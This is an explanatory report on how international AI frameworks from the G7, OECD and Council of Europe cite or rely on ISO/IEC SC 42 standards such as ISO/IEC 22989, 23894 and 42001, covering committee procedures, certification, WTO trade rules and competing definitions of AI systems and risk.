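# ISO/IEC AI standards in international frameworks: the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and national AI policy

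## What SC 42 publishes and how a policy framework can rely on it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards, which are documents that set an agreed meaning for a term or an agreed way to measure something or run a process. ISO dates from 1947, is based in Geneva and has members in more than 170 countries, with one national standards body for each. The British Standards Institution (BSI) represents the United Kingdom, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States. The IEC does similar work for electrical and electronic technology. The two fields overlap in computing, so the organisations run a joint committee, JTC 1. The *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) describes it as the place where ISO and IEC develop information technology standards that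 apply across domains. Its Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) writes the standards on artificial intelligence.

The G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and many national governments have written their own AI frameworks. A policy text can cite an SC 42 standard by number, cite an ISO standard from another committee, or refer only to "international technical standards". Readers easily confuse these, so it takes some care to establish whether a framework relies on SC 42's work.

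### The committee and its votes

At a plenary in Vladivostok, JTC 1 resolved to set up SC 42, and the governing boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal in November 2017, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The committee first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. At that meeting, it added societal concerns to its programme of work in response to comments from ISO's management board (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, 2025). SC 42 writes JTC 1's own AI standards and guides the other ISO and IEC committees whose subjects now involve AI, from medical devices to banking.

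In September 2025 the committee had 49 participating members, which vote, and 26 non-voting observing members. It had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way. At the end of 2020 ISO had listed 31 participating members, 16 observers and 6 publications, so most of what a policymaker could cite today is less than six years old. By April 2026 *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue page from the standards seller iTeh, listed 45 publications. These include some documents on big data, a subject SC 42 inherited from an earlier group, and many technical reports, which survey a topic and set no requirements.

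National standards bodies vote on SC 42's standards, and each country has one vote whatever the size of its AI industry. Companies, universities and ministries supply experts, who take part through national delegations. Outside organisations such as the OECD can follow and contribute as liaisons but cannot vote. A text starts as a committee draft, which the members debate until they reach consensus. It then goes out as a draft International Standard, which needs the approval of at least 75% of the member bodies that cast a vote. The same threshold applies to the final draft (ISO, 2026). The process is slow, but it produces standards with broad agreement. In late 2024 the heads of SC 42's five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, countries that otherwise agree on little in AI policy.

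SC 42's publications are not binding in themselves. According to the International Trade Centre's *International standards*, a voluntary standard becomes a technical regulation only when a regulatory authority references it. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* gives the example of Malaysia, whose electrical rules make compliance with standards mandatory for 31 categories of household appliance. A customer can also achieve much the same effect by writing a standard into a contract.

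### Five documents that policy texts are likely to cite

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, sets out terms and concepts for AI. SC 42's other standards build on it, and it is the natural source for a drafter who needs a definition of "AI system". Most ISO standards cost money, which is awkward for a public rule that depends on one. In April 2023 SC 42 backed a request to make ISO/IEC 22989 free.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing risks from AI. It depends heavily on ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, which a different committee wrote. The text, which iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) reproduces in part, keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds AI-specific advice on some points. In the process it describes, an organisation consults the people concerned, sets the scope and its criteria for judging risk, identifies, analyses and evaluates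 the risks, chooses treatments, and monitors, reviews and records the outcome. SC 42 added nothing to some of the ISO 31000 principles. For example, the entry for the principle that risk management should be structured and comprehensive contains only a note that there is no specific guidance beyond ISO 31000. The entry on including stakeholders advises organisations to seek dialogue with diverse outside groups because AI can affect so many people. Annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, and map the process onto the life cycle of an AI system.

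A policy framework that cites ISO 31000 gets most of the process in ISO/IEC 23894, but it has not relied on SC 42. In both documents, "risk" covers any deviation from an organisation's objectives, good or bad. A regulator who uses "risk" to mean harm to the public, and cites either document without saying so, brings in a broader idea that starts from the firm's own objectives.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation directs its AI work. An organisation can be certified against it, but not against guidance such as ISO/IEC 23894. Two companion documents followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and societies, covering when to make the assessment, at which stages of the life cycle, and how to document it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds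 AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems, so that certificates from different bodies are roughly equivalent.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and what a certificate shows

A hypothetical firm of eighty people sells software for ranking job applicants. To meet ISO/IEC 42001, it first works out which laws, customers and other parties affect its AI work, and whether it acts as developer, provider or user of each system. It then sets out the scope of its management system in writing, listing the products, teams and sites covered. Senior management issues an AI policy and assigns responsibility for carrying it out.

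Planning takes the most work. The firm sets criteria for which risks it will accept and assesses its ranking tool against them. It chooses how to treat the risks and compares those treatments with a list of controls annexed to the standard, on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and information for users. In a "statement of applicability", it explains why it included or left out each control. Separately, the firm assesses how the tool could affect the people it ranks and society. It also sets objectives for its AI work and plans how to reach them.

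The firm must then carry out the plan and provide the staff, skills and documentation it calls for. It repeats the risk and impact assessments at set intervals and when something significant changes, such as the model behind the ranking. It monitors the results, audits itself and reports the findings to management. When it finds that it has not met a requirement, it corrects the fault and addresses the cause. ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, has the same layout.

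If the firm wants a certificate, it hires an independent certification body, since ISO does not certify anyone. The auditors read the documents, interview staff and sample records to see whether the firm follows its own procedures. A certificate normally runs for three years, with shorter audits in between.

The certificate means an outsider has checked that somebody at the firm is responsible for AI risk, that the firm has assessed the effects on applicants and kept the records, and that it has a way to deal with faults. The tool may still rank applicants unfairly, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and no limit on the gap between the tool's scores for men and women. The firm chose its own risk criteria, so a competitor with a much higher tolerance for error could hold the same certificate. The certificate's scope may also leave out the product on offer, so a careful buyer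 asks for the scope statement as well.

Evidence about a particular model must come from tests of that model. SC 42 has published some material for this, including a specification for measuring how well a model classifies and another on treating unwanted bias. Work on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI systems. A policy that points developers of large language models to ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026 therefore gives them a well-developed way to organise their work, but very little on how to show that the model is safe.

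### Four ways of relying on a standard

The strongest link between a policy text and a standard is a *named reference*, which cites the standard by number. For example, a procurement rule might require suppliers of hiring software to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC recommend this method to lawmakers because the reference replaces detailed technical requirements in the law itself. The drafter must decide whether to include a year. In ISO's usage, a reference with a year means that edition only, while one without a year means the latest edition. An undated reference keeps a rule current but lets a committee outside the legislature change what the rule requires. A named reference can also be quite weak, as when a footnote credits ISO/IEC 22989 for a definition without requiring anyone to follow the standard.

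A *crosswalk* is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. One row might match a code's instruction to consider harm to the public before release with the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 and the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005. A firm that has done the work for one framework can then reuse it for the other. A crosswalk does not make either framework depend on the other, and the matched requirements may correspond only loosely. Anyone can draw up a crosswalk, so its authority depends largely on whether the body behind the framework wrote or endorsed it.

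*National adoption* means that a country publishes the international text as its own national standard. In Europe, for example, the standards organisation CEN approved ISO/IEC 23894 without modification on 12 February 2024, as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024. CEN's internal rules then required the standards bodies of 34 countries, including the EU members, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, to give it national status by August 2024 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The Slovenian edition is dated 1 May 2024. Because the standards bodies acted under CEN's membership rules, their adoption of the text does not show that governments endorsed it, and the guidance remained voluntary. Adoption does make the standard easier for a ministry to cite later, because it is already in the national catalogue.

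The loosest tie is a *general reference*, in which a framework supports "international standards" or "international technical standards" without citing any. The phrase could cover standards from SC 42, standards from the IEEE (an engineers' association), or standards not yet written. On its own, it is poor evidence that the drafters had SC 42 in mind. It can still have legal force, and the best example comes from trade law.

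### The WTO rule

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted limits on how they regulate products, so that technical rules do not become hidden protectionism. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a member that needs a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them. The duty covers both existing standards and those whose completion is imminent, which is relevant in a field with 61 projects in progress. A parallel duty covers the procedures governments use to check that products comply.

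The WTO also presumes that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it accords with the relevant international standard and pursues one of the legitimate objectives listed in the agreement, such as national security, the prevention of deceptive practices or the protection of human health or safety. Another member can try to rebut this presumption, but it gives a trade ministry a solid reason to prefer an ISO/IEC text to a national one.

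The exception is wide. A member may depart from an international standard that would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching its legitimate objective, for instance because of fundamental technological problems. A government that wanted proof of a model's safety could reasonably argue that a management-system standard does not provide it. The article also does not oblige members to regulate. But the duty is enforceable. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru against a European regulation that reserved the name "preserved sardines" for a single species, because an international food standard let other species carry the name with a qualifier. Peru had to show, and did show, that the standard was effective and appropriate for Europe's aims.

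It is less clear how much AI regulation the rule covers. The agreement deals with products and the ways of making them, and leaves services to other WTO rules. It fairly clearly covers AI inside a medical scanner or a toy, but may well not cover a chatbot offered over the internet. A law on how a company organises its AI work is also hard to bring under an agreement about the characteristics of goods. Article 2.4 does not name a standards organisation, so a government could try to satisfy it with a relevant international standard from a body other than ISO or IEC.

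## Committee records: the ties with the IEEE, the ITU and the OECD

The IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, write their own AI standards, which a government could cite instead of SC 42's. The OECD writes policy. SC 42 has formal ties, called liaisons, with all three. The records of these liaisons contain much evidence that the bodies were in contact, but very little that one changed another's text.

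### What a liaison can do

Every committee follows the rules for these ties in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026). An organisation in category A works with the whole committee. It receives the documents, attends meetings, comments on drafts and can send experts to the working groups that write them. Its experts may lead a project or chair a working group, and it may propose a new standard. The committee must treat its comments like those of a national standards body, but the organisation has no vote.

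An organisation in category C joins a single working group. It takes full part in the drafting there but cannot lead it, and it attends the committee's own meetings only as an invited observer. Its representatives speak for the organisation, whereas experts sent by a category A organisation act in a personal capacity. The OECD and the ITU are both in category A, so an OECD expert who helps draft a standard does not commit the OECD to the result. Both organisations could have chosen category B, which is for intergovernmental organisations that only want to follow the work.

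Liaison organisations have no vote, but this matters less early on than at the end. Working groups decide by consensus, and the committee must seek the backing of liaison organisations for each document that interests them. If one refuses, the committee may, but need not, treat the refusal as "sustained opposition", a kind of objection for which the Directives have a special procedure. Once a draft goes to ballot, only the national bodies decide.

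The national bodies also control admission. An applicant must be a non-profit organisation with relevant expertise and a process for consulting its stakeholders. A category A applicant must also be a legal entity with members worldwide or across a broad region. ISO or IEC first consults the national body of the country where the applicant is headquartered. The committee's participating members then vote, and the applicant needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

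### Who has one

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 17 liaisons in category A and 2 in category C in September 2024, according to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported 19 in category A by November. In June 2026 ISO listed 26 in category A and 3 in category C, so category A had grown by about half in less than two years. SC 42 sometimes gives a much larger total, more than 80 in late 2024, but most of those liaisons are with other ISO and IEC committees, on subjects from railways to dentistry.

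The IEEE, the ITU, the OECD, UNESCO, the WTO and the European Commission are in category A on the June 2026 list. The European Parliament is in category C. The Council of Europe is not on the list, although SC 42's 2024 plan mentions it, along with the OECD and the G7, among the targets of its "strategic outreach". The Council of Europe could probably apply, but the G7 could hardly do so, because it is not a legal entity.

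Organisations are sometimes in contact before they set up a formal liaison, so a missing liaison is weak evidence that two organisations do not talk. For example, UNESCO gave the keynote at SC 42's plenary in April 2022, and the committee approved a liaison with UNESCO at its next plenary, that autumn.

### How an IEEE standard becomes an ISO/IEC standard

The IEEE reported in July 2025 that its portfolio included more than 100 AI-related standards (IEEE, 2025). Some IEEE standards also become ISO/IEC standards through a cooperation agreement between ISO and the IEEE. Under the agreement's "fast track", national bodies vote on an existing IEEE standard as a complete draft, without an ISO/IEC working group writing it from scratch. If the national bodies approve it, the standard carries the names of ISO, the IEC and the IEEE.

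A committee of the IEEE Computer Society wrote IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard that gives engineers a process for dealing with ethical concerns while they design a system. It gives no specific guidance on how to design algorithms that apply values such as fairness and privacy (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). The standard was republished in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. According to the new edition's foreword, it was adopted by SC 7, JTC 1's subcommittee for software and systems engineering.

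SC 42 did not write or adopt this standard, so a policy text that cites it relies on the IEEE's engineers and on SC 7's decision to accept their work.

SC 42 and the IEEE cover some of the same subjects. SC 42 has a technical report on ethical and societal concerns, ISO/IEC TR 24368, and in April 2023 it agreed to ballot a proposal for guidance on addressing them. In October 2021 it had agreed to ballot proposals on the transparency of AI systems and on unwanted bias. The IEEE has standards on transparency (IEEE 7001) and bias (IEEE 7003). The overlap is not complete, since IEEE 7000 sets out a design process for systems of any kind, while ISO/IEC TR 24368 is an overview of the issues in AI. The two organisations seem to work mostly separately, since the five joint working groups described in SC 42's 2024 plan are all with other ISO or IEC committees.

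### One letter to SC 42 and its reply

The ITU keeps a public register of the formal letters it exchanges with other standards bodies. One of these letters is a request from a group set up to coordinate work on machine learning in telecommunications. According to ITU's *Joint Coordination Activity on Artificial Intelligence (JCA-AI)*, an ITU study group created it in July 2022. The group compiles a "machine learning standardization roadmap", an overview of the relevant standards.

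On 13 November 2024 the group invited 25 committees and organisations to contribute to the roadmap, including SC 42, the IEEE and the web standards body W3C. It had already written to SC 42 about the roadmap earlier that year. The ITU's register lists six replies. One of the ITU's own study groups replied in January 2025, and SC 29, the JTC 1 subcommittee for audio and image coding, replied in March. SC 42's reply, the last of the six, is dated 2 July 2025, more than seven months after the request.

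This looks like routine coordination. A roadmap is useful because it can stop two committees from accidentally writing the same standard, but listing a standard there does not mean that the ITU has built on it. The register gives only the title, sender, recipients and date of each letter, so it is good evidence that contact took place but does not show whether it had any influence.

The ITU also follows the work in person through its liaison officer to JTC 1, who reported back in May 2025 on the parent committee's last two plenaries. The ITU has since revised the coordination group's terms of reference to cover artificial intelligence as a whole and called the group's tenth meeting for June 2026 in Geneva (ITU, 2026).

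### The shared database

ISO, IEC and the ITU cooperate more visibly at leadership level. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 proposed an exchange for information about AI standards. In October 2024, at their first AI standards summit in New Delhi, the three organisations offered to set up a database by 2025. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the ITU built it with the IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the AI Standards Hub, a British body. The database opened in July 2025 during the ITU's AI for Good summit, which included a day on standards that the ITU ran with ISO and IEC. By the following summer, the contributors also included the European telecommunications body ETSI and Korea's TTA, according to ITU's *AI for Good 2026* (2026).

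ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* describes a collection of more than 870 standards and related publications, some still in development. If the database includes all of SC 42's publications and current projects, they make up about an eighth of the collection. Companies that a government refers to the database will therefore find mostly other committees' work.

The database sorts its entries by industry and by use. Each entry links to an external page where the reader can download or buy the document. This makes the database a useful catalogue for a ministry that wants to know which documents exist. The three organisations also work together on ways to detect deepfakes and verify where images and video come from. In July 2025 the collaboration published papers on the standards and policy questions involved.

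### The Seoul summit

Korea's standards agency hosted the second summit in Seoul on 2–3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), a press release from the opening day, gave an expected attendance of more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reported about 270 from 49 countries. The ITU counted after the event, so its figure is probably more accurate.

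The three organisations issued a one-page Seoul Statement with four commitments. They would consider how AI interacts with people and society when they write standards, improve their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other, bring a wider range of people into the work, and collaborate with governments and companies on training. The statement contains no deadline or budget, although the ITU describes it as a way to turn high-level visions into concrete steps. It also cites no specific standard, from SC 42 or anyone else, and refers only to "international standards" in general, even though standards bodies wrote it.

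The Council of Europe sent its Deputy Secretary General, Bjørn Berge, to the AI Standards Summit. His speech, published as the Council of Europe's *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, describes its AI treaty as complementing the standards bodies' work and giving them a legal and ethical foundation on which their standards may rest. This reverses the usual idea of reliance, since the standards would rest on the treaty, which would not need to cite them.

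In 2026 the ITU took further steps, some of them alone. In its *AI for Good Member States Briefing* (2026), it promised to add training based on standards to the shared database. In July it launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. The group is meant to develop frameworks for digital identity and for keeping agents accountable throughout their life cycle, according to Davison's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026). SC 42 could reasonably regard the accountability of AI systems as its own subject, so the summit and the database have evidently not led to a strict division of labour.

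### What passes between SC 42 and the OECD

The OECD gave a keynote at SC 42's plenary in spring 2021. In the same year, SC 42 sent comments, through its OECD liaison, Rohit Israni of Intel, on a draft OECD framework to help policymakers classify AI systems by the opportunities and risks they present.

Israni, in *Comments on OECD Framework to Classify AI Systems* (2021), described the draft as well aligned with SC 42's work, particularly in its approach to risk management, which is based on another committee's standard, ISO 31000. Israni said the draft lacked an overview of terms such as "trustworthiness", "explainability" and "transparency", and asked the OECD to fill the gap by citing SC 42's technical report on trustworthiness, ISO/IEC TR 24028. Israni also suggested citing SC 42's published documents on big data.

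The most ambitious suggestion was Israni's proposal to use ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 38507 (a standard on the governance of AI within organisations) after a system had been classified. A policymaker who had judged a system to be risky would need to tell its developer what to do about it, and the OECD framework did not cover that step.

The proposal was sensible but came too early, because all three standards were still in development. SC 42 had published only one of the eight documents on trustworthiness and ethics that Israni recommended, so the OECD would have had to refer its readers mostly to drafts.

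These comments are the clearest surviving example of SC 42 trying to shape an OECD text, but they do not by themselves show that the OECD agreed with what the committee wanted. There is even less evidence that the OECD influenced SC 42. The OECD can comment on SC 42's drafts and send experts to its working groups, but the committee's plenary summaries, which record talks, ballots and new liaisons, do not credit any wording to the OECD. Finding out whether either body borrowed from the other would require comparing their published texts, such as their definitions of an AI system.

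### The dispute over who takes part

Israni's employer brings up critics' old complaint that industry dominates standards committees and that few of their members know much about human rights. The subject was prominent enough for the UN human rights office to publish a report on technical standard-setting in 2023. A standard takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend them all, but few charities can. The subject matter also goes well beyond engineering. When a working group drafts guidance on impact assessment, as SC 42 did in ISO/IEC 42005, it has to decide which effects deserve attention, and a discrimination lawyer might choose differently from a software developer.

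SC 42 partly addresses this by giving outside groups liaison status. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) have category A liaisons, so they can propose new standards as well as comment on drafts. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civil liberties, is in category C and can take part in drafting. Efforts to bring in more such groups are under way. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), then in its tenth edition, reports on the work of SC 42 and its European counterpart so that outsiders can follow it and join in.

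Still, these are three organisations out of 29, and none of them can vote. Much of the rest of the list is made up of industry associations and other technical bodies, such as MedTech Europe and the Cloud Security Alliance. Civil society groups have a real chance to change a text while a working group is drafting it, if they can spare someone who understands both the technology and the procedure. If they lose the argument there, they can only hope that a national body takes up their objection. They can also join a national standards body's AI committee and try to influence that country's vote, but companies take part in those committees too.

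It is hard to measure how far industry dominates SC 42. The committee had more than 800 experts in 2024, and its public list of officers gives each person's national body but not their employer. Every working group chair on the November 2024 list came through a national body, although the rules also allow category A organisations to supply chairs. Governments can also be an organised interest. 付 (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, reports that China's market regulator had organised leading companies and research institutes to head 29 foundational AI projects at ISO and IEC.

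The Seoul Statement's commitments on human rights and wider participation suggest that the standards bodies take the criticism seriously. The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology sector, took part in the summit, and GNI (2025) treated standards as one part of a rights-based approach to governing AI. But the statement does not change the liaison rules. Under the 2026 Directives, a human rights organisation that wants to become a liaison still needs approval from two-thirds of the national bodies voting, and liaisons cannot vote.

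## What the G7, OECD and Council of Europe texts say

A voluntary guide for companies that the OECD released in February 2026 is the only one of the three bodies' main AI texts that names SC 42's standards. The G7's code of conduct, the OECD's AI Principles and the official commentary on the Council of Europe's treaty support technical standards only in general terms. There is better evidence that SC 42 borrowed from the OECD, because its definition of an AI system largely repeats the OECD's wording from 2019.

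### The G7's code of conduct

In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code of 11 actions for developers of the most advanced AI systems. Action 10 encourages developers to help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. It mentions watermarking, testing methods, ways to authenticate content and trace its origin, cybersecurity policies and public reporting, with particular emphasis on standards that would help people distinguish AI-generated content from other material. It also calls for developers to work with "Standards Development Organizations" but does not name any.

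The code expands a shorter text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, whose passage on standards mentions only watermarking. The code lists more subjects but still names no standards bodies, although it refers by name to the OECD AI Principles, the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises and the UN's principles on business and human rights.

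This is partly because ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, two months after the code. But ISO/IEC 23894 was already available, and it would have suited Action 5, under which developers apply a risk management framework across the life cycle of their systems. The G7 calls the code a living document, so it could still add a reference.

Much of the list in Action 10 also lies outside SC 42's field. Within JTC 1, SC 27 writes the information security standards, and SC 29 has developed a standard on trust in digital images. Testing is the listed subject closest to SC 42's work, but SC 42's standard for testing generative AI was still a proposal in April 2026. A developer could follow Action 10 conscientiously by working on watermarks with SC 29 or an industry consortium, without using any SC 42 documents.

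### The OECD's AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone involved in AI and five recommendations to governments, together known as the AI Principles. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, but it is not legally binding. The OECD last revised it in May 2024.

Under the recommendation on international co-operation, governments should promote "multi-stakeholder, consensus-driven global technical standards for interoperable and trustworthy AI". A passage on research funding also mentions the use of standards, but both references are general. SC 42 fits the quoted description fairly well, although critics of its membership might dispute "multi-stakeholder". The IEEE could also claim to fit it.

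Many mentions of "standards" in OECD documents refer to the OECD's own policy instruments, not to ISO standards. The OECD calls the Recommendation the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and it uses the same word for its instruments on privacy and business conduct.

### Two definitions of an AI system

The OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system in November 2023. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a collection of AI definitions, reproduces the 2019 version. SC 42's definition came between the two OECD versions, in ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022).

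| Element | OECD, 2019 | ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | OECD, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Machine-based | Engineered | Machine-based |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| How it works | Not stated | Not stated | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
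| Effect | Influences real or virtual environments | Not stated | Can influence physical or virtual environments |
| Variation | Levels of autonomy | Levels of automation (in a note) | Levels of autonomy, and adaptiveness after deployment |

The most important difference today is over objectives. People choose the task a language model trains on, but the model may pick up goals from its data that nobody wrote down. One AI agent may also get its instructions from another. The OECD's "explicit or implicit objectives" covers both cases. Under SC 42's wording, a company could argue that a system pursuing a goal it picked up in training falls outside the definition. The argument would probably fail, because somebody usually sets the system a task at some point, but legislators have no reason to leave room for it.

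In another respect, SC 42's definition is the broader one, because it lacks the OECD's requirement that a system infer how to generate its outputs. That requirement helps to exclude ordinary software that follows fixed instructions. A payroll program is an engineered system that produces decisions for human-defined objectives, so on a literal reading it would meet SC 42's definition. A note in ISO/IEC 22989 mentions AI techniques, but only as something the system can use.

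SC 42 very probably took its wording from the OECD, directly or indirectly. The phrase about human-defined objectives is identical, and the note on levels of automation differs from the OECD's 2019 sentence on autonomy by a single word. ISO/IEC 22989 also has an annex that maps its AI life cycle onto the OECD's. SC 42 could have taken the wording indirectly because the European Commission used the same phrase about objectives in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. That proposal also listed "content" among the outputs, so the OECD did not necessarily copy SC 42 when it added the word in 2023. The OECD says it wanted to make clear that the definition covers generative AI.

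SC 42 has not followed the OECD's change on objectives. National bodies finished voting in November 2025 on a first amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), which was still unpublished in April 2026. The draft adds terms such as "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt". It bases its definition of "generative AI system" on the existing definition of an AI system, which it does not change. In October 2025 SC 42 also registered a second amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025), but the register gives no details of its content.

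Most other drafters have stayed close to the OECD's definition of an AI system. The glossary of the OECD's 2026 guidance lists four texts that adopt the definition, refer to it or depart from it only slightly: the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's treaty, the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST is a partial exception because its framework cites both the OECD's 2019 text and ISO/IEC 22989 as sources, and describes an AI system as "engineered or machine-based". The citation of ISO/IEC 22989 is a named but weak reference to SC 42's work.

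*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) concludes that this convergence has helped to harmonise policy but has also spread the ambiguities of the original sources. It finds a bigger problem with the term "AI model", which drafters often define only in relation to a system. For example, SC 42's draft amendment defines an AI model as a model used in an AI system, which is little help to a government that wants to regulate models separately from systems.

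### The OECD's guidance for companies

The OECD released its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* at the India AI Impact Summit, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from AusNCP, the Australian office that promotes the OECD's business guidelines. The voluntary guidance applies those guidelines to AI. It is meant for developers, companies that only use AI, and suppliers of data, finance and computing power.

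The OECD describes due diligence as a six-step process. Each step begins with a table of related provisions in other frameworks, 18 of them at the first step. The OECD cites four SC 42 standards by number.

| Step | SC 42 standards named | Main subjects of the matching provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management | ISO/IEC 23894, 38507, 42001 | Leadership, governance, AI policies |
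| 2. Identify and assess harm | ISO/IEC 23894, 42001, 42005 | Risk and impact assessment |
| 3. Stop, prevent and reduce harm | ISO/IEC 23894, 42001 | Risk treatment, data quality |
| 4. Track results | ISO/IEC 23894, 42001 | Monitoring, performance evaluation |
| 5. Communicate | ISO/IEC 23894, 42001 | Reporting, communication |
| 6. Remedy harm | None | None |

These are named references in a crosswalk, and they carry some authority because the OECD drew up the crosswalk itself. They are also quite detailed. For assessing harm, for example, the OECD points to the ISO/IEC 42005 clause on actual and potential impacts.

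The tables include ISO/IEC 23894, 42001 and 38507, which Rohit Israni recommended to the OECD in 2021. The OECD has thus done something close to what SC 42 asked for, though Israni's letter may have had no influence, since the standards were published and well known by 2026.

The guidance does not depend on the ISO standards, because its six steps for companies would be the same without the ISO rows in its tables. The OECD warns that the tables do not show equivalence, since the frameworks differ in scope. At steps 2 to 5, the tables put ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 in a single row with the same clause numbers, so a company that uses only ISO 31000 gets the same match as one that uses ISO/IEC 23894.

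The guidance names four SC 42 standards in its tables, but its bibliography lists none of them, though it does include ISO 31000 and a standard on information security incidents. The glossary compares the OECD's terms with those in ISO 31000, ISO/IEC Guide 51 (a guide to writing about safety in standards) and IEEE 7000, none of which comes from SC 42.

### Two meanings of "risk"

The glossary shows that ISO 31000 and the OECD mean different things by risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own. The OECD uses it to mean the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society, including harm that a company is linked to only through its suppliers or customers. ISO is not consistent, since Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The EU AI Act uses almost the same words.

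Suppose an employer uses a tool that scores recorded interviews and marks down people with speech impairments. In a year, it wrongly rejects 30 of 2,000 applicants for this reason. Few of them learn why, and the employer estimates that one case in a hundred will lead to a claim costing £20,000. The expected cost of claims is 30 × 0.01 × £20,000, or £6,000, while repairing the tool would cost £50,000.

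An employer that cares only about costs could follow the process in ISO 31000 correctly and accept the risk. The standard also allows an employer to make equal treatment or compliance with discrimination law one of its objectives, in which case the same 30 rejections would count heavily.

Under the OECD's guidance, the employer would first consider how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it, and then how likely it is, so the £6,000 would not settle the matter. Thirty people have lost the chance of a job, other people now have those jobs, and the tool will make the same mistake next year. The OECD also lists CV-sorting software as an example of a potentially high-risk use. Since the employer caused the harm, it should stop using the tool in this way and put things right, perhaps by reconsidering the applications or paying compensation. The tool's developer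 should act too if its design contributed substantially to the harm.

SC 42 addresses this through the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the employer must consider the results when it assesses its risks, so it could not properly leave out the 30 applicants just because they are unlikely to sue.

This closes much of the gap in what a company has to examine, but less of the gap in what it has to do. The employer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not oblige it to compensate anyone. The OECD thinks existing frameworks cover remedies and the involvement of affected people less fully than its own framework does. The table on remedies lists no ISO standards, which fits that view. This is weak evidence alone, because the table also omits the Council of Europe's assessment method, which the OECD says elsewhere provides for access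 to remedies.

*New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a response from OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, calls the OECD's guidance useful but criticises it for failing to identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment. The OECD chose not to commit to a list of risks so that the text would not go out of date. Each company must therefore work out its own priorities, much as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, though the OECD expects it to justify them by the severity and likelihood of the harm.

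### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention places duties on states, but it binds only those that ratify it. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and gained ten signatories that day, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office keeps a current list of signatures and ratifications.

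The Council of Europe's AI treaty uses the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system almost word for word and does not cite any ISO or IEC standard. Article 12 requires states to take measures, as appropriate, to promote the reliability of AI systems. The explanatory report, an official commentary that does not bind states, says in general terms that standards, technical specifications and methods of checking compliance could help with this. Standards could give developers and users shared expectations of a system and some justified confidence in it.

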